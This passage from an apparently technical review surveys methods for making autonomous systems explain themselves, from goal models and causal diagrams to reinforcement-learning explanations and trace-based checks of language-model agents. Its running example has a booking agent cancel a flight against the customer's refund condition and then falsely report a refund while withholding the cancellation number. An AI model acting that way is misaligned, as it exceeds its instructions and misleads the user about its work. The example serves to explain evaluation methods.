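Another way to save work is to reuse documents that engineers write anyway. In behaviour-driven development, they describe each expected behaviour as a "given, when, then" scenario before writing the code. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) turns these scenarios into answers to why-questions, using processor exceptions as a case study. The method can explain only behaviour that engineers have specified. Automated tests can check the code against the scenarios, but if the tests miss a fault,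 the explanation may describe what the processor should have done rather than what it did.

### Goals and beliefs as reasons

People often explain an action by a goal and a belief. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. Engineers can program an agent in the same terms. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (the goals it pursues) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). If the autonomous ferry worked this way, it would choose the plan of slowing down and passing behind a sailing boat because its goal was to keep clear of other vessels and it believed the boat was crossing ahead. Its explanation could simply report that goal and belief.

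In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff argues that beliefs and desires are a natural basis for explaining autonomous systems because people already use them to explain their own behaviour. He adds "valuings", which are roughly an agent's preferences. Others have added emotions, as when a health agent explains that it called the hospital because it was scared of low blood sugar. Such an explanation may be easy to follow, but it is faithful only if a variable representing fear influenced the call.

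Goal models do something similar for software that is not a BDI agent. Beyer and colleagues describe a purely conceptual 2012 proposal by Bencomo and others to trace each behaviour back through a chain of goals to the requirement behind it. A developer could then see how a requirement had led to unexpected behaviour.

In both approaches, engineers have to write down the goals and how they relate to each other. For a BDI agent, they also have to write down the conditions for each plan. Because a BDI agent runs on these definitions, a record of the goal and belief that selected a plan stays accurate when engineers change the definitions. A separate goal model can become outdated. If the harbour authority replaces the rule on passing distances and nobody updates the model, the ferry could explain a wide turn by citing a requirement that no longer exists. Attaching goals to a neural policy is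 even riskier, because the policy may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

An explanation can also be faithful and still mislead. If the radar misidentified a buoy as a sailing boat, "I turned because a sailing boat was crossing" would correctly state the classification that caused the turn. An engineer could use it to find the radar fault, but a passenger would wrongly think there had been a sailing boat.

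### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram uses arrows to link variables from cause to effect, for example from fog to a wider passing distance, and from that distance to a late arrival. Unlike a goal, it can explain results that nobody wanted. Schwammberger (2021), in *A vision about dynamic updates of causal diagrams for self-explainability*, proposed diagrams that change while autonomous vehicles manoeuvre in city traffic. Beyer and colleagues describe this as a theoretical extension of MAB-EX that produces explanations in a limited form of natural language. They also review Kridalukmana and others, who have built software that runs a causal network in a driving simulator and displays an explanation when an event calls for one.

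Somebody has to choose the variables in a hand-built diagram and draw the first arrows. Later updates can't make up for a variable that the system never measures. If no sensor records the current in the harbour, the ferry's explanation might attribute a delay to fog when the current caused it.

Learning causal links from data saves some of this work, but data mostly show which things occur together. A ferry in fog sounds its horn and arrives late, so a method that relies on correlation alone might identify the horn as a cause of delays. *Improving Causal Learning Scalability and Performance using Aggregates and Interventions* reports that causal knowledge about smart homes is hard to obtain because the homes differ so much. The same team's earlier method starts from every possible relation, discards variables that do not correlate, and looks for causes among the rest. Interventions help in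 a smart home, where software can switch on a heater and record what warms up, but a ferry operator cannot stage near-collisions to learn what causes them.

*Why Did I Fail?* describes robots that use a learned causal model to explain failures at stacking cubes and dropping spheres into a container. The software searches for the closest situation in which the action would have worked and reports the difference, for instance that the upper cube was too high and too far to the right. What robots learn in simulation may not carry over to reality. When transferred from simulation to reality, the models were 70% accurate for one task and 72% for the other. An explanation based on a wrong prediction could lead an engineer to correct the wrong thing.

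Even a correct diagram can show that fog delays ferries without showing that fog delayed a particular ferry. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for actual causes*, argue that non-expert users usually want the facts that caused a particular event, whereas much of the research is about which factors contribute in general. In *CIRCE* (2024), the same authors write that most causal methods rely on a model of the whole system, often built in advance, which makes answers slow to compute and hard to interpret.

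*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* describes CEMA, a method that needs only a model that predicts how the surroundings will develop, rather than a fixed causal diagram. CEMA samples many ways in which the situation could have gone differently and uses them to rank the causes of a decision. It found the relevant causes in four simulated driving scenarios. However, if the model predicts other road users poorly, the ranking will be poor too.

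### Why explanations of the parts do not explain the whole

Winikoff's example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it did not stop. The system replies that there was a car close behind and that no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator asks further about the second reason and eventually learns that the image-processing software had not recognised the pedestrian as a person, because the packages they were carrying hid them from view.

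He gives the car three components. The first handles sensing and control, the second applies rules for common situations, and the third plans for unusual ones. A decision not to stop could pass through all three. The first component detects an obstacle, rules out braking because of the car behind, and hands over to the second. The second rejects a lane change and hands over to the third, which selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option.

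Each component could correctly explain its own part: there was a car behind, a lane change was unsuitable, and hitting an object does less harm than hitting an occupied car. Together, these statements make the collision sound reasonable because every later step used the first step's incorrect label, "obstacle". The planner's first principle was to avoid harming pedestrians, so it would probably have chosen differently if the pedestrian had been labelled correctly. To explain the collision, the system has to trace that label to the component that produced it.

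"Why didn't you change lanes?" is harder still to answer, because the system must work out which component could have chosen to change lanes. Explanations of different components may also take different forms, such as highlighted pixels for one and goals for another. Sometimes no single component is responsible, as when several agents follow a shared protocol, and Winikoff leaves that case open.

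Winikoff proposes an architecture in which each component has its own explainer and recorder, and the user has a single interface. An answer can refer to other components, so the interface can send follow-up questions to them. An explainer that uses only recordings stays separate from the system but may need a lot of storage. One that can also query its component could rerun image software on the same picture, with variations, to find out why it missed a pedestrian. Winikoff presents this as a research programme and has not built it.

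Smart homes have a milder version of the problem, and researchers have built a system to address it. Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022), in *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, observe that many devices share control of a home, but its residents expect one coherent explanation, as if a single agent had made every decision. In their design, specialised components explain what they know locally, and a central component called Spotlight combines their explanations. Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues (2022), in *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes*, tested a version of this design on a physical model house fitted with sensors.

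Each local explainer translates its device's readings into shared terms, so Spotlight does not need to handle each brand of thermostat separately. Suppose a resident asks why the living room is cold. The thermometer's explainer reports that the room counts as cold, the heater's explainer reports that the heater is off, and the window's explainer reports that somebody opened the window ten minutes ago. If the heater's explainer also reports that an open window switches the heater off, Spotlight can link the cold room to the open window. When a resident adds or removes a device, its explainer is added or removed too, and nobody has to rewrite the central component.

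People still have to supply each device's translation into shared terms, and these translations can go out of date. Houze and colleagues point out that the meaning of "cold" depends on the month and the person. If the system still used a winter threshold in July, it might find nothing to explain even though the resident felt cold. The explanation would also be incomplete if a device such as a portable heater had no explainer. The design alone would not solve Winikoff's case, because a local explainer for the camera would pass on "obstacle" as a fact.

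Another approach combines the models of a system's parts and searches for conflicts between them. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) applies this to a wind park whose control system orders a turbine into normal operation. The turbine starts adjusting its blades instead, which is not one of the three states in the control system's model of it. A solver checks whether the turbine could have reached the state the control system expected, given all the turbine's assumptions about its own condition and the weather. If not, the software removes conflicting assumptions until that state is reachable, and the removed assumptions form the explanation. In this case, the explanation is that the wind was above the turbine's limit.

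The method gave correct explanations in every test, but the time it took rose from 0.22 seconds for a turbine model with 10 states to 71.52 seconds for one with 31. In a second example, going from one autonomous vehicle to ten raised the time only from 0.07 to 0.60 seconds. More detail within a model, and the longer event sequences that came with it, therefore added much more time than extra vehicles did. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider solving such problems in real time infeasible and plan to store explanations for situations they expect. Like the hand-written tree, these stored explanations would cover only what somebody foresaw.

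In *Multi-scale model-based explanations for cyber-physical systems*, Diaconescu, Houze and colleagues propose explaining large systems, such as city traffic, at a higher level of abstraction. This should simplify the explanation, but it could hide a fault in a single component, such as a misread camera image.

### How far the field has got

Beyer and colleagues' review shows how few of these designs work in practice. Their search in April 2025 found 507 papers. They kept 154 after reading titles, abstracts and keywords, and 105 after reading the full texts. Only 24 of the 105 met their definition of self-explainability, and they admit to some flexibility in counting even those. They also propose six levels, which the ferry can illustrate:

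| Level | What the system can do | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It gives no explanation | The ferry turns without comment |
| 1 | It holds an explanation that someone can retrieve while it runs | The operator can look up the reason for the turn |
| 2 | It recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | A screen gives the reason as the ferry turns |
| 3 | It adapts explanations to different audiences | Passengers and engineers get different accounts |
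| 4 | It refines explanations through questions or experience | A passenger can ask why the sailing boat had priority |
| 5 | It explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone relevant | The ferry can also explain what it would do if the boat stopped |

In the review's classification, no realised system exceeded Level 2. Of the 24 papers, 13 describe realised systems, eight at Level 1 and five at Level 2. The Level 2 systems are Houze and colleagues' smart home, the driving simulator, a model car, an aircraft assembly line and a detector of camouflaged objects. The other 11 papers describe concepts, some with partial prototypes, and none is intended to exceed Level 4.

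The levels measure what a system can do, not whether its explanations are true. A ferry that gave a wrong reason for every turn could still qualify for Level 2. The scale also ranks explaining itself unprompted above answering well. Debrief, the simulated pilot of 1994, tested its explanations by rerunning its own decisions, but it answered only when asked, so it would probably reach Level 1 at best. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and none of the 24 papers tested whether its explanations were robust.

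The review may also have missed some systems. Its search required a word such as "self-explaining", "self-diagnosis" or "self-reflection", so it could have missed work published only under names like "explainable planning" or "explainable agency". It also excluded papers from before 2001, book chapters and anything matching "education". The reviewers searched ScienceDirect, which supplied 359 of the 507 papers, for a list of exact phrases that included "self-explainable" but not "self-explaining". Their search of Springer's library returned only 11 papers, and they kept none of them. They found no realised system above Level 2, but one may still exist.

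Newer work suggests that methods for building self-explaining systems are not yet mature. Dominik and Drechsler wrote in July 2026 that existing approaches remained high-level and often lacked clear steps for implementation. A month later, Leue and colleagues wrote that they knew of no generally applicable guide to developing self-explaining systems.

Language models may change this, at least for Levels 3 and 4. Li and colleagues list explaining logs and decision models among the uses of language models in adaptive systems. A language model can easily reword an explanation for a passenger or an engineer and answer follow-up questions, which designers of earlier systems had to script. But if the system has recorded the wrong cause, the language model will repeat that error in a fluent explanation.

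## How can the decisions of a learned policy be explained?

Explanations built from goals, rules or scenarios depend on engineers having written those down, and a policy learned through reinforcement learning may contain none of them. For example, an autonomous ferry might slow down because its policy's estimate of future reward is higher for slowing, at 61, than for holding course. Explaining that choice requires knowing which expected outcomes the 61 represents, and a list of the ferry's inputs doesn't show them.

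*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) illustrates the problem with video streaming. A controller picks the picture quality for every few seconds of video. It earns reward for high quality and loses reward when the quality changes or the video stalls. The paper compares two moments with similar download times, chunk sizes and amounts of buffered video. The controller chose medium quality at the first moment and high quality at the second. LIME, the input-scoring method, ranked the same inputs highest for both choices and for the quality that the controller had rejected.

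Patel and colleagues found the difference only when they estimated what would follow each choice. At the first moment, high quality would probably have made the video stall later, and at the second it would not. They picked this pair to motivate their method, so we can't infer from it how often LIME fails this way. But LIME failed here for a general reason, which is that it scores only the inputs, while the controller picks actions for their consequences.

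### Splitting the reward

Designers usually build a reward by adding up several things they care about. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep these parts separate during training. If each reward is a sum over types *c*, then so is the return that the agent expects:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q_c*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward of type *c* to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose a cloud controller must either add a server as traffic rises or wait:

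| Reward type | Add a server | Wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Running cost | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Switching | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | +3 |

The controller adds a server because 4 is more than 1. This is because the gain in response time (6) outweighs the two costs (3 in total), as the last column shows.

Three reward types are easy to read, but some agents have more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. In the example, response time is enough by itself. The explanation then adds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. Without the gain in response time, the running cost alone would favour waiting, so the explanation includes running cost and leaves out switching. It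 might read "The controller added a server because faster responses should outweigh the higher running cost."

Splitting an agent's estimate of future reward into parts, one for each type of reward, only helps explain its decisions if the parts describe what the agent will really do. An earlier method trained each part separately, so each part estimated the reward the agent would get if all its later actions served that type of reward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its estimate for gold included gold bars elsewhere that it could still have collected but never did.

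Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by first finding the next action *a*⁺ with the highest total, and then updating every part as if the agent will take that action:

*Q_c*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r_c* + γ *Q_c*(*s′*, *a*⁺) − *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) ]

This method provably reaches the correct value for each part when the values fit in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world a version with a simple network came very close to the correct values.

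The method also produced a result its developers had not expected in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a rocket. The agent gets a large reward for landing safely, a large penalty for crashing, and small "shaping" rewards, such as one for slowing down, to help it learn. Near the landing pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. The agent landed well, so nobody would have noticed this by watching it.

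It is reasonable to call such an explanation faithful, because the agent chooses by comparing the totals of these numbers. But the numbers can be wrong, and the table doesn't show why the network estimates 8 for response time. In an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) suggest tracing each number back to the training experiences that shaped it, which would help a developer who wants to correct the estimate.

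Engineers also have to split the reward before training starts. CrystalBox removes this requirement. It runs a finished controller, unchanged, on recorded network conditions in a simulator and trains a second neural network to predict how much reward of each type will follow an action. However, the predicted outcomes may not be what led the policy to choose that action. If the controller picked high quality because of an accidental pattern in its inputs, CrystalBox could correctly forecast smooth playback without revealing the pattern.

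### Finding the decisions worth explaining

An adaptive system makes far too many decisions for anyone to study a chart of each. Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested their method, XRL-DINE, on 62,000 time steps. It combines reward decomposition with an idea from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which picks out noteworthy moments in an agent's history. XRL-DINE shows developers three kinds of information:

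- An *important interaction* is a decision where one type of reward strongly favours a different action. For the cloud controller, running cost by itself favours waiting. If the gap is large enough, the dashboard marks the decision and names waiting as the alternative.
- A *reward channel extremum* is a moment when every available action should lead to a better situation than the present one, or every action to a worse one. To find these moments, the software trains a model of the system's surroundings on stored experience.
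- *Reward channel dominance* is a chart of how much each type of reward contributes to each action. One version subtracts the worst value for each type, so that only the part that can affect the decision remains. Adding a server then gets 6 from response time, while waiting gets 2 from running cost and 1 from switching.

Feit and colleagues applied this to SWIM, a simulated web application. Its software can add or remove servers and change the share of requests that receive optional content, such as recommendations. The reward combined user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, weighted 4, 2 and 1. In one episode, the software responded to an increase in requests by cutting optional content to zero and the number of servers from ten to eight. The dashboard showed that optimising for revenue alone would have led to more servers for most of the episode.

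At the last step before the software added a server, it chose to do nothing, and adding a server came a close second. User satisfaction contributed most to that choice, but without the small contribution from running costs, the software would have added the server. A developer who wanted the server sooner could therefore start by looking at the weight on running costs, even though user satisfaction has four times the weight.

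Developers can set thresholds that control how many decisions the XRL-DINE dashboard marks, from almost none to all of them. This matters because *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that too many kinds of highlight in one video summary can confuse people. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023) later tested XRL-DINE with users.

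Feit and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on only one system, and they acknowledge its limitations. A new server takes time to start, whereas cutting optional content works at once, so the software may favour the quicker remedy for reasons the chart does not make clear. Reward types that depend on each other are also hard to interpret. XRL-DINE works by splitting *Q*-values, so it cannot be used with the large family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly without learning them. The software also keeps learning, so each chart describes the policy only at one step.

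### Searching for a different decision

The ferry passenger might prefer to hear what would have made the ferry hold its course. Moving the sailing boat 50 metres might have been enough, but the ferry could not have done that.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search instead for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the policy would decide differently. They judge each sequence by three properties:

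- *Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence. Fewer is better.
- *Fidelity*, in their narrower use of the word, is how likely the policy is to take those actions. Suppose an agent could go to a door after picking up either a red key or a blue one, and its policy favours the blue. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is then true but misleading, because the agent would hardly ever do that.
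- *Stochastic certainty* is how often the sequence really ends in the different decision, given that the surroundings also change by chance.

The search gives each sequence a penalty and looks for the lowest:

*L* = α*R* + β*F* + γ*S*

*R* is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *F* is 1 minus the probability that the policy takes all the actions. For example, if the policy would take three successive actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and *F* is 0.64. *S* is 1 minus the share of trials in which the different decision follows. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each property.

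To find a good sequence, the software builds a tree of possible futures in a simulator. It tries each available action from the current state, then each action from the resulting states, and searches mainly the branches with low penalties. It replays each sequence several times to estimate its certainty. Finally, it discards every state in which the policy would not choose the action the user asked about.

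Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to generate an alternative state directly. In a small game about shooting a dragon, GANterfactual-RL always produced an alternative, but the agent would have taken the requested action in only 58% of them. RACCER's alternatives all passed that test, but it found one for only 75% of the requests. About two thirds of its failures involved an action that a well-trained agent would never take in that game. Finding no alternative is reasonable in those cases, and it could even be useful for a developer to know that no situation would have led the agent to take that action.

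*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) moves from these toy problems to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages, using 38 facts about the stations, the weather and the day. The paper presents EARL, a software library that contains GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER. The researchers chose 100 of 306 states where the gap between the best and the worst action was large. All four methods found an explanation for 99% of these states.

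| Method | How it finds an alternative | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACCER, tree search | Explores actions from the present state | 191.2 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | Evolves sequences of future actions | 34.8 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | Evolves alternatives to past actions | 70.7 s | 100% | 59% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Generates a state with a trained network | 0.00073 s, after about 16 hours of training | 82% | 69% |

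With Advance, the ferry's explanation might be that if it slows for another 20 seconds, it will be able to resume its course. With Rewind, the explanation might be that if the ferry had slowed at the harbour entrance, it would not have needed to turn. A passenger probably wants the forward-looking explanation, and an investigator the backward-looking one.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers accepted any change of decision, so moving seven bikes instead of eight would have counted. The explanations were also long. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 facts (31%), and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Few people could say which of those changes mattered. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, though the earlier RACCER study included user tests.

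Plausibility here means obeying three capacity rules, one of which is that a station cannot hold more bikes than it has room for. The search methods obey them automatically because they only visit states that the simulator can produce. GANterfactual-RL broke them in 18% of cases, which a developer would have to filter out.

For a physical system, the simulator is probably the bigger obstacle. The search has to return to the same moment repeatedly and try something different each time, and Gajcin and colleagues had to modify the bike simulation before it could start from an arbitrary state. A real harbour can't be returned to its state at 10:42, so the ferry's operator would need a simulator that includes currents, radar errors and the habits of other skippers, as well as a record detailed enough to set it up. The resulting explanation would be true of the real harbour only as far as the simulator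 matches it. A wait of 35 seconds would also be too long for an operator deciding whether to take over, but it would be fine for an announcement at the berth.

Developers can also ask how the *policy* would have to differ. *BXRL* (2026) describes COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level, and adapts the method to particular behaviours. For a driving agent that collides too often, the result might be a policy that slows down more often when a vehicle is close ahead and otherwise drives as before. This points more directly to a repair than describing a different traffic situation would. But several equally small changes may have the same effect, so a developer who runs the method twice may get two different answers.

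### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many policies take images as input, and researchers often explain their decisions with *saliency maps*, heat maps that show which parts of the image affected the decision. One common method blurs a small region, measures how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the image. Other methods calculate the effect from the network's gradients or hide whole objects.

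Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raised the main objection to saliency maps. The 90 papers they reviewed used the maps to support 46 claims about agents, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. Usually, researchers saw a bright region on the map, watched the agent play, and thought of a story that fitted both. Some of these stories could not be refuted, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

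They then tested three such explanations themselves, using versions of Atari games whose state they could change. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to dig a tunnel to get the ball behind the wall. The heat map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the bright region should have moved with it. But the region did not follow the tunnel reliably, and its brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

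In heat maps of the maze game *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers changed the score in four ways, for example by fixing it or making it jump at random. The agent played worse by differing amounts, but the heat maps looked much the same each time. From watching the maps, the researchers also suspected that enemies grew brighter as they came closer. Measurements showed almost no relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies barely changed their brightness.

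These experiments covered two games and one type of agent, and they do not rule out that the *Breakout* agent was aiming at tunnels. But they show that a plausible reading of a heat map can fail when tested. One likely reason is that blurring creates images the game would never produce, and a network's response to those may be a poor guide to how it plays.

Atrey and colleagues still think saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses. They propose that each one state which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. Someone can then change those objects and see whether the prediction holds. Debrief ran much the same test on its simulated pilot in 1994, except that the program itself supplied the list of facts to remove.

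*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports an interview with a developer who had used a map of what an agent was responding to as it played the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The map showed that the agent was responding to irrelevant background. The developer suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm. The agent then improved, which is at least some evidence that the suspicion was right. Wu and colleagues' own tool lets users test an explanation on the spot by editing what an agent observed and seeing whether its action changes.

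Another check can be done without a hypothesis. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) report in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as important and see whether the agent performs much worse. Removing the unimportant parts should make little difference. A map that fails this check is not worth reading, but passing is weaker evidence, because removal can produce the same unnatural images as blurring and the check does not test how people interpret the map.

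### Policies that people can read

All these methods try to explain a network that nobody can read. Another reply to the objection is to use a readable policy instead. Saulières describes several forms, including decision trees, short programs, state machines and simple linear formulas.

A common way to get a decision tree for a learned policy is to record what the trained network does in many situations and fit a tree to the record. The tree's value as an explanation depends on whether it then replaces the network. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree only approximates it, and Milani and colleagues point out that such a copy may also fail in situations missing from the record. One developer interviewed by Wu and colleagues had a tree that explained obvious moves correctly but sophisticated ones wrongly, which is close to useless because people mostly ask about surprising moves.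 If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, so its faithfulness as an explanation is largely no longer in question.

The replacement may perform worse. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, try to keep the loss small in bridge maintenance, where a policy decides each year whether to repair parts of a bridge. Ordinary trees ask yes-or-no questions, and the usual training methods for neural networks cannot adjust those gradually. So they start with a "soft" tree, which sends each case down both branches with probabilities given by

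σ(*z*; *T*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*/*T*))

Here *z* is a weighted sum of the bridge's condition data and *T* is a "temperature" that falls during training. If *z* is 0.5, the case goes down one branch with a probability of 62% at a temperature of 1. At 0.01, the probability is practically 100%, so the soft question has become an ordinary yes-or-no one. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them towards zero, and the software then removes questions that no longer affect anything.

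The final tree may still do worse than the soft one. Milani and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind lost performance at that last step. A bridge authority might accept a small loss for a rule that an inspector can check by hand, though over thousands of bridges the loss could add up to a lot of money. In other tasks the loss may be negligible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tree programs that matched the networks they came from and that people could edit.

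"Readable" can also promise too much. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) produces programs for scheduling jobs in a factory. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining whenever

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO rises with the number of available operations, and ST rises as their durations vary more. A specialist who knows all five abbreviations can follow this and check any decision with a calculator, but a shift supervisor probably could not. The method's developers have not yet tested it on people.

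Most researchers use size as a stand-in for readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from a tree step by step, showing which ones are removed and whether performance suffers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures how much time and memory a policy needs to run, because user studies are expensive. Size does matter, since a full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, more than anyone would read. But the factory rule would do well on any such measure because it is tiny.

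A tree is also readable only if its inputs mean something to people, such as the distance to the nearest vessel rather than the brightness of one pixel. On the ferry, a tree could replace the part that steers, but the part that recognises sailing boats in camera images would most likely remain a neural network.

Even a short and faithful rule leaves out the purpose of the action. An engineer who reads "Add a server when more than 40 requests are waiting" knows exactly when the cloud controller will act. But the rule contains nothing about response time or cost, and the engineer would still need something like the table of expected rewards to learn why the limit is 40 and not 60.

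## How can the actions of language-model agents be explained?

Explanations of a reinforcement-learning policy can usually draw on a numerical reward and a fixed list of actions. An agent built on a language model may have neither while it runs, and its next action can be almost any text or any call to a program. Most attempts to explain such agents start from the long record they leave in readable language.

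*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the agent's reasoning engine. Other parts take in the request, keep a memory, and call tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Larger systems divide the work among several specialised agents that share a memory.

Suppose a customer sends a booking agent this message: "Cancel my Thursday flight to Lisbon if I can get all my money back, and send me the cancellation number." The agent plans its steps, looks up the booking, notes the booking number and cancels the flight. It replies that a refund of 240 euros is being sent and that the customer can get the cancellation number by phone. The ticket turns out to be non-refundable, and the customer asks why the agent cancelled the flight.

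Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write such a run as a sequence:

τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T)

At each step, *s* is the agent's internal state, *a* is the action it takes and *o* is what it observes in return. They argue that an explanation has to cover the whole sequence of steps, because an agent succeeds or fails over all of them. In the Lisbon case, the call that cancelled the flight was valid and contained the right booking number, but the agent never used its tool for looking up fare rules. One can only notice this omission by comparing the cancellation with everything that came before it.

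### Feature scores and checks on whole runs

Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs. For single predictions, they trained two small models to sort online job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs, and used SHAP and LIME to score how much each word mattered. They then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the words kept their ranking. The correlation between the rankings before and after, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.86 for the simpler model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

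For the agents, they collected 50 runs on TAU-bench Airline, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 33 on AssistantBench, a set of research tasks on the web. Another language model, GPT-5, acted as judge. It read the execution trace of each run without being told whether the run had succeeded, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on six kinds of problem. On the airline tasks, it flagged them this often:

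| Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Departed from the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Missed an error or did not recover from it | 68% | 68% |
| Chose an unsuitable tool | 26% | 29% |
| Called a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Errors in tracking the state were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. An agent makes such an error when, for example, it keeps using an old flight date after the customer has changed it. Runs flagged for this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without the flag. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents often recovered from them or were attempting more complicated tasks.

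To combine the two kinds of explanation, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six verdicts, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. The scores showed which problems mattered most across all the runs, with the user's intent first and state tracking second, but not where any particular run had gone wrong. This is a fair warning about feature scores, but the result was almost inevitable, because six verdicts on a whole run contain no information about its steps. The study also did not measure how often the judge identified the right step.

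The figure of 2.7 describes a correlation, so it does not establish that losing track of the state made the runs fail. A difficult request might cause both the confusion and the failure, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to lose track. Testing for a cause would require correcting the state partway through a failed run and seeing whether the run then succeeds. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern did not appear on AssistantBench, where 45% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones were flagged, but only two runs there succeeded.

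The results also depend on the judge, and Chaduvula and colleagues report no comparison of its verdicts with human ones. Judges can do badly on this kind of material. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used a smaller model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether similar customer-service runs had failed, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. Success depended on the final state of a database, and the conversation could end as politely in a failed run as in a successful one.

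### Comparing actions with evidence

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model for a narrower task. The method first splits the user's goal into separately checkable requirements. At every step, it then checks whether the agent's next action relies on each requirement being settled, and whether the trace contains evidence that it is. Evidence can be internal, such as the agent's own notes, or external, such as a tool's output.

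Applied to the Lisbon flight, the method might give this result:

| Requirement | Did the agent act as if it was settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Thursday booking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded |
| Confirm that a full refund is available | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| Cancel the flight | Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded |
| Give the customer the cancellation number | No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence |

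The customer wanted to cancel only if they would get a refund, so by cancelling, the agent treated the refund as confirmed. No tool had returned the refund rule and the agent had written nothing about it, which makes the requirement "Ungrounded". The last row records a different fault, in which the agent told the customer to phone for a cancellation number that the booking system had already returned.

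A language model proposes the entries in such a report, and each entry must cite the part of the trace that supports it. Fixed rules then discard entries with missing or unsuitable support and determine the labels. Finally, a language model turns the report into plain text and may use only what the report contains. The customer might read, "The agent cancelled your flight as if a full refund was available, but it had not checked the refund rule."

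This explanation would be just as accurate if the ticket had actually been refundable, because Vineis and colleagues aim to show how the agent reached its result, not whether the result was right.

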